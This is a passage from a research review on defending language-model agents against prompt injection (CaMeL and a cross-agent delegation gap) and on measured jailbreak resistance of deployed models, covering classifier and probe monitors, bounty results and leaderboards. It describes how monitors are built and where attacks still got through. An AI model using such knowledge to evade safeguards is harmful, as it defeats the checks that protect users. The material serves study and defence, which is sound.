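In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap. CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. When the first agent pastes untrusted text into its request to a second, the second agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any system of delegating agents that reads untrusted data, even if every agent runs CaMeL.

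Few attacks in their fixed benchmark exploited the weakness successfully. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another in this way. Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. With it in place, no attack on the benchmark succeeded, but it lowered the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

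Simplified versions of CaMeL may offer much less protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control that kept CaMeL's principle but only checked the commands an agent was about to run. The control produced no measurable drop in successful attacks, though *INFUSE* warns that this result doesn't extend to every version of CaMeL. CaMeL's guarantee comes from keeping untrusted text away from the planner, so a version that lets the planner read everything doesn't provide that guarantee.

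This line of work looks more cumulative than most research on attacks and defences for language models. Critics found specific gaps, explained which assumption had failed, and repaired the gaps while keeping the central idea, much as cryptographers do when they respond to a new attack.

### Did earlier failures lead to it?

CaMeL's main parts came from outside adversarial machine learning and did not depend on the field's long series of broken image defences. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces its split between two models to a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and its tracking of information to computer-security research from as early as 1977.

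The failures probably did affect who took up these ideas, and why. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many image defences, co-wrote the CaMeL paper. In 2024 Carlini had told alignment researchers to keep the adversarial-example problem out of the problems they were trying to solve. CaMeL does this, since its main guarantee doesn't depend on whether a model can resist an attack. The record of broken defences gave researchers a good reason to stop relying on the model, though it didn't provide an alternative design.

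Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote the paper in which Rando and colleagues see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" for language models. That now seems too pessimistic for prompt injection, at least where a user's request determines in advance what the agent should do. It is still hard to dispute for jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, whose request CaMeL trusts. The harm is in the text of the answer, so taking away the model's tools would not prevent it.

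## Whether deployed AI systems have become harder to attack

Companies mostly protect their models from jailbreaks with layers of imperfect safeguards. The best evidence on whether this works comes from people who attack the finished products.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Expert attackers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first system took them 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

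The attackers could adapt to each system, so this comparison avoids the main fault of static evaluations. Luck alone is also unlikely to explain the difference. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the attackers had the same chance of success in every minute, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time, or 1/(1 + 42). But the institute may have chosen this pair because the difference was so striking, which would make luck more plausible than this calculation implies.

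One pair of systems can't establish a trend, especially as the institute doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same developer. Davies reported that the latest models from different developers could take his team from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold difference can appear without any improvement over time.

The two times also measure different work, because only the 7 hours include inventing the attack, while the 10-minute attack was already public. If someone published the 7-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocked it. On the other hand, Davies said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, so with the skills they had six months earlier, the attackers might have needed longer than 7 hours.

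### Why one model can be both hard and easy to break

Davies's team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards on other harmful subjects. The institute explains that a company may add a monitor for only one kind of misuse. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

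Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect. An attacker can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a comparison of how AI agents behave.

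The institute expects safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent it for good, since other developers will eventually match any dangerous ability and some of them will release the weights. Strong safeguards on the leading models give society time to prepare, but not much, because the best open-weight models are only months behind.

### How layered safeguards work

The institute credits three additions for the gains: better refusal training, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, monitors that check conversations as they happen, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic has published the design of its monitors in some detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built the first version in three steps:

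1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model wrote requests and answers of each kind. The team then varied them by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. They trained two filters on this material. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer while the model is writing it, and can cut it off partway through.

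Developers testing a prototype defence offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew out detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people who knew how the system was built took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

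A revised version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. No human attackers targeted this version, so the best evidence of robustness and the evidence of low overhead came from two different systems.

Cunningham and colleagues largely fixed this problem a year later by paying attackers to test each new design. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

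| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Computing cost, with the first design as 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small filter that refers suspicious cases to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that refers suspicious cases to a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

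The probe in the last design is a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate filter, and the system combines the scores from both. The probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes, so it is harder to fool both.

The computing power required fell greatly, but it is uncertain whether the final design is more secure than the one before it. If both had failed at the same rate, a test of this length would still have found one vulnerability or none in the final design about half the time. There is better evidence that the three newer designs improved on the first. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate.

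Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also failed to find one for the third design, but outside experts later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Who pays for the refusals

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handled 10 million exchanges a day would block 5,000 of them, some of them rightly. That rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the first design. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine tenths but is not a like-for-like comparison.

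Chemists, biologists and security workers probably get more than their share of wrong refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the probe in the newer system raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the filters did. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack, while their adversaries face no such limits. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model are and are not meant to block, which at least helps security teams predict what the model will refuse.

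### The same attacks on four companies' models

Tests by different teams are hard to compare, so in July 2026 FAR AI tried the same attacks on several companies' models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 forbidden requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

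| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

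The evaluation was static, meaning that no attack changed in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks as too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The two passes are less informative than the two failures, because an adaptive attack might have succeeded where the static ones did not.

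Anthropic had also trained its first filters on known jailbreak techniques and combinations of them, so Claude's result mainly shows that a familiar kind of attack no longer works. The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of random search with FAR AI's tools, and a skilled attacker might succeed for less with another method. FAR AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the result as "not a certificate of safety".

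The scoring may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic scorers with human judges, the scorers missed 23.6% of the successful answers. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology the scorers missed about a third, so the same attack would score about 67% and not count. The problem is probably smaller than this suggests, because strong jailbreaks produce fuller answers that are harder to miss, and the scorers still detected ten biological jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues used the same scorers for every model, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between companies.

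Progress within a company can be uneven too. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological attacks, but in each of the other four areas it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues point out that a person refused by one model can try another. For abilities that several models share, public safety therefore depends more on the least protected model than on the best protected one.

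### Newer trackers, and what they count as a break

By December 2026, companies had replaced several of these models, and newer trackers covered their successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private tests with attacks from its public contests. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. Keeping the attacks private stops developers from training on them. Contestants can adapt their attacks to the models in a contest, but the test is still static when Gray Swan reuses those attacks on a later model.

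The contests are a harder test. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them at the 0.3% rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1000). Measures that limit repeated attempts, such as closing accounts, can therefore matter as much as lowering the rate further.

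Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public tests with a new one based on common jailbreak techniques. The index also scores whether models answer harmless requests about the same subjects, so a model that refuses everything can't score well. It tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without separate filters, since a determined attacker would run them that way.

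Tests without an attacker are much weaker evidence of security. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on a standard safety benchmark, but every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks.

| Measurement | Can the attackers adapt? | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
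| Anthropic's paid testing | Yes | Attacks that answer more than five of eight questions |
| FAR AI's leaderboard | No | Attacks that work on at least 75% of requests in one area |
| Gray Swan's contests | Yes | Share of single attempts that succeed |
| Gray Swan's benchmarks | No | Share of single attempts that succeed |
| Artificial Analysis's index | No | Refusals of harmful requests, balanced against answers to harmless ones |

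These measurements can't be converted into one another. News reports may use "jailbreak" for both a single harmful answer and an easy method that unlocks a whole subject, though the second is far more dangerous. Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with its partners in Glasswing, a project to find software flaws. A shared scale would let testers report how severe a jailbreak is as well as whether one exists, much as cryptographers estimate the work an attack requires. But companies have an interest in rating their own failures as minor, so outsiders should also be able to rate them.

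### Research or spending?

Davies doubts that smarter models are much harder to jailbreak, partly because of a contest his team ran with Gray Swan. The R² between models' resistance to attack and their scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, was 0.097, so the scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that its monitor can't.

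GPQA is a narrow measure of ability, and some kinds of capability probably do help. Timm and colleagues say that letting a model reason for longer generally makes it harder to jailbreak. But capability can't explain why the same model took 5 hours to break on one subject and 10 minutes on another. Davies attributes the difference to the company's investment in safeguards for the first subject.

The same comparison limits how much credit published research deserves. Every developer can read the same papers, yet the cost of breaking their models varied more than a hundredfold. Research can't explain that gap by itself, but differences in spending and attention can. The research may still have been necessary for the systems that did well, because their developers needed specific methods to spend money on.

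The methods behind Constitutional Classifiers drew on earlier research. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier moderation filters, an argument by Kim and colleagues that filtering a model's output would stop many jailbreaks, and work by Perez and colleagues on using one language model to attack another. For their automated tests, they followed a published method of combining simple jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues trace their probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio on understanding the layers of a neural network.

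The older research on image classifiers contributed more to testing than to the defences. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and cite the 2019 testing guide and a security textbook in support. Sharma's team first tried the nearest equivalent of adversarial training, which was to train a model on successful attacks, but what it learned didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They then turned to filters, which still used a version of adversarial training because they were trained partly on machine-generated attacks.

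The literature is hard to separate from company spending because companies write some of the papers. Sharma and Perez, who led work on the first Constitutional Classifiers, also co-wrote one of the studies of filters that their paper cites.

The gains came largely from filters and quick repairs around the model, the kind of protection that Eykholt and colleagues said the standard threat model left out. This also fits the prediction of those who think the field chose the wrong problem.

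Companies with weaker safeguards provide a partial test of how much published research has helped. FAR AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that developers have publicly described defences against each class. The strongest safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and repair. If the weaker developers catch up within a few months by copying published methods, the research explains much of the improvement. If they also need a year or more, experience inside each company probably matters more.

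### Can outsiders check the results?

Rando and colleagues object that secrecy prevents rigorous testing, and the measurements of live systems provide many examples. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their filters to protect the system. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that the UK institute had published results for five models without naming them, and that other researchers couldn't corroborate evaluators' private tests. The institute's comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours has the same weakness.

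FAR AI named its models but withheld the details of successful attacks from the public. It offers them on request to governments, developers and established security researchers. It also showed the companies its findings before publication so that they could improve their defences. Withholding the details is the responsible choice, but it makes the July results hard to reproduce.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that independent researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to report it to the company. Fewer people may therefore attack a system and report what they find, which makes a lack of reported breaks less reassuring.

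Secrecy most weakens claims about improvement over time, because outsiders can't go back and attack the older system as it was. It matters less for a successful jailbreak, which a developer can confirm by running it, even if the public never sees it. Several teams using different methods have also found wide differences between models, so that finding doesn't depend on any one secret test.

Companies could keep old versions of their safeguards running for approved testers. A team that had attacked neither the old version nor the new one could then test both in the same month, running several separate searches for a jailbreak on each. This would remove the effect of attackers' growing experience and show how much the time needed to find a jailbreak varies by luck.
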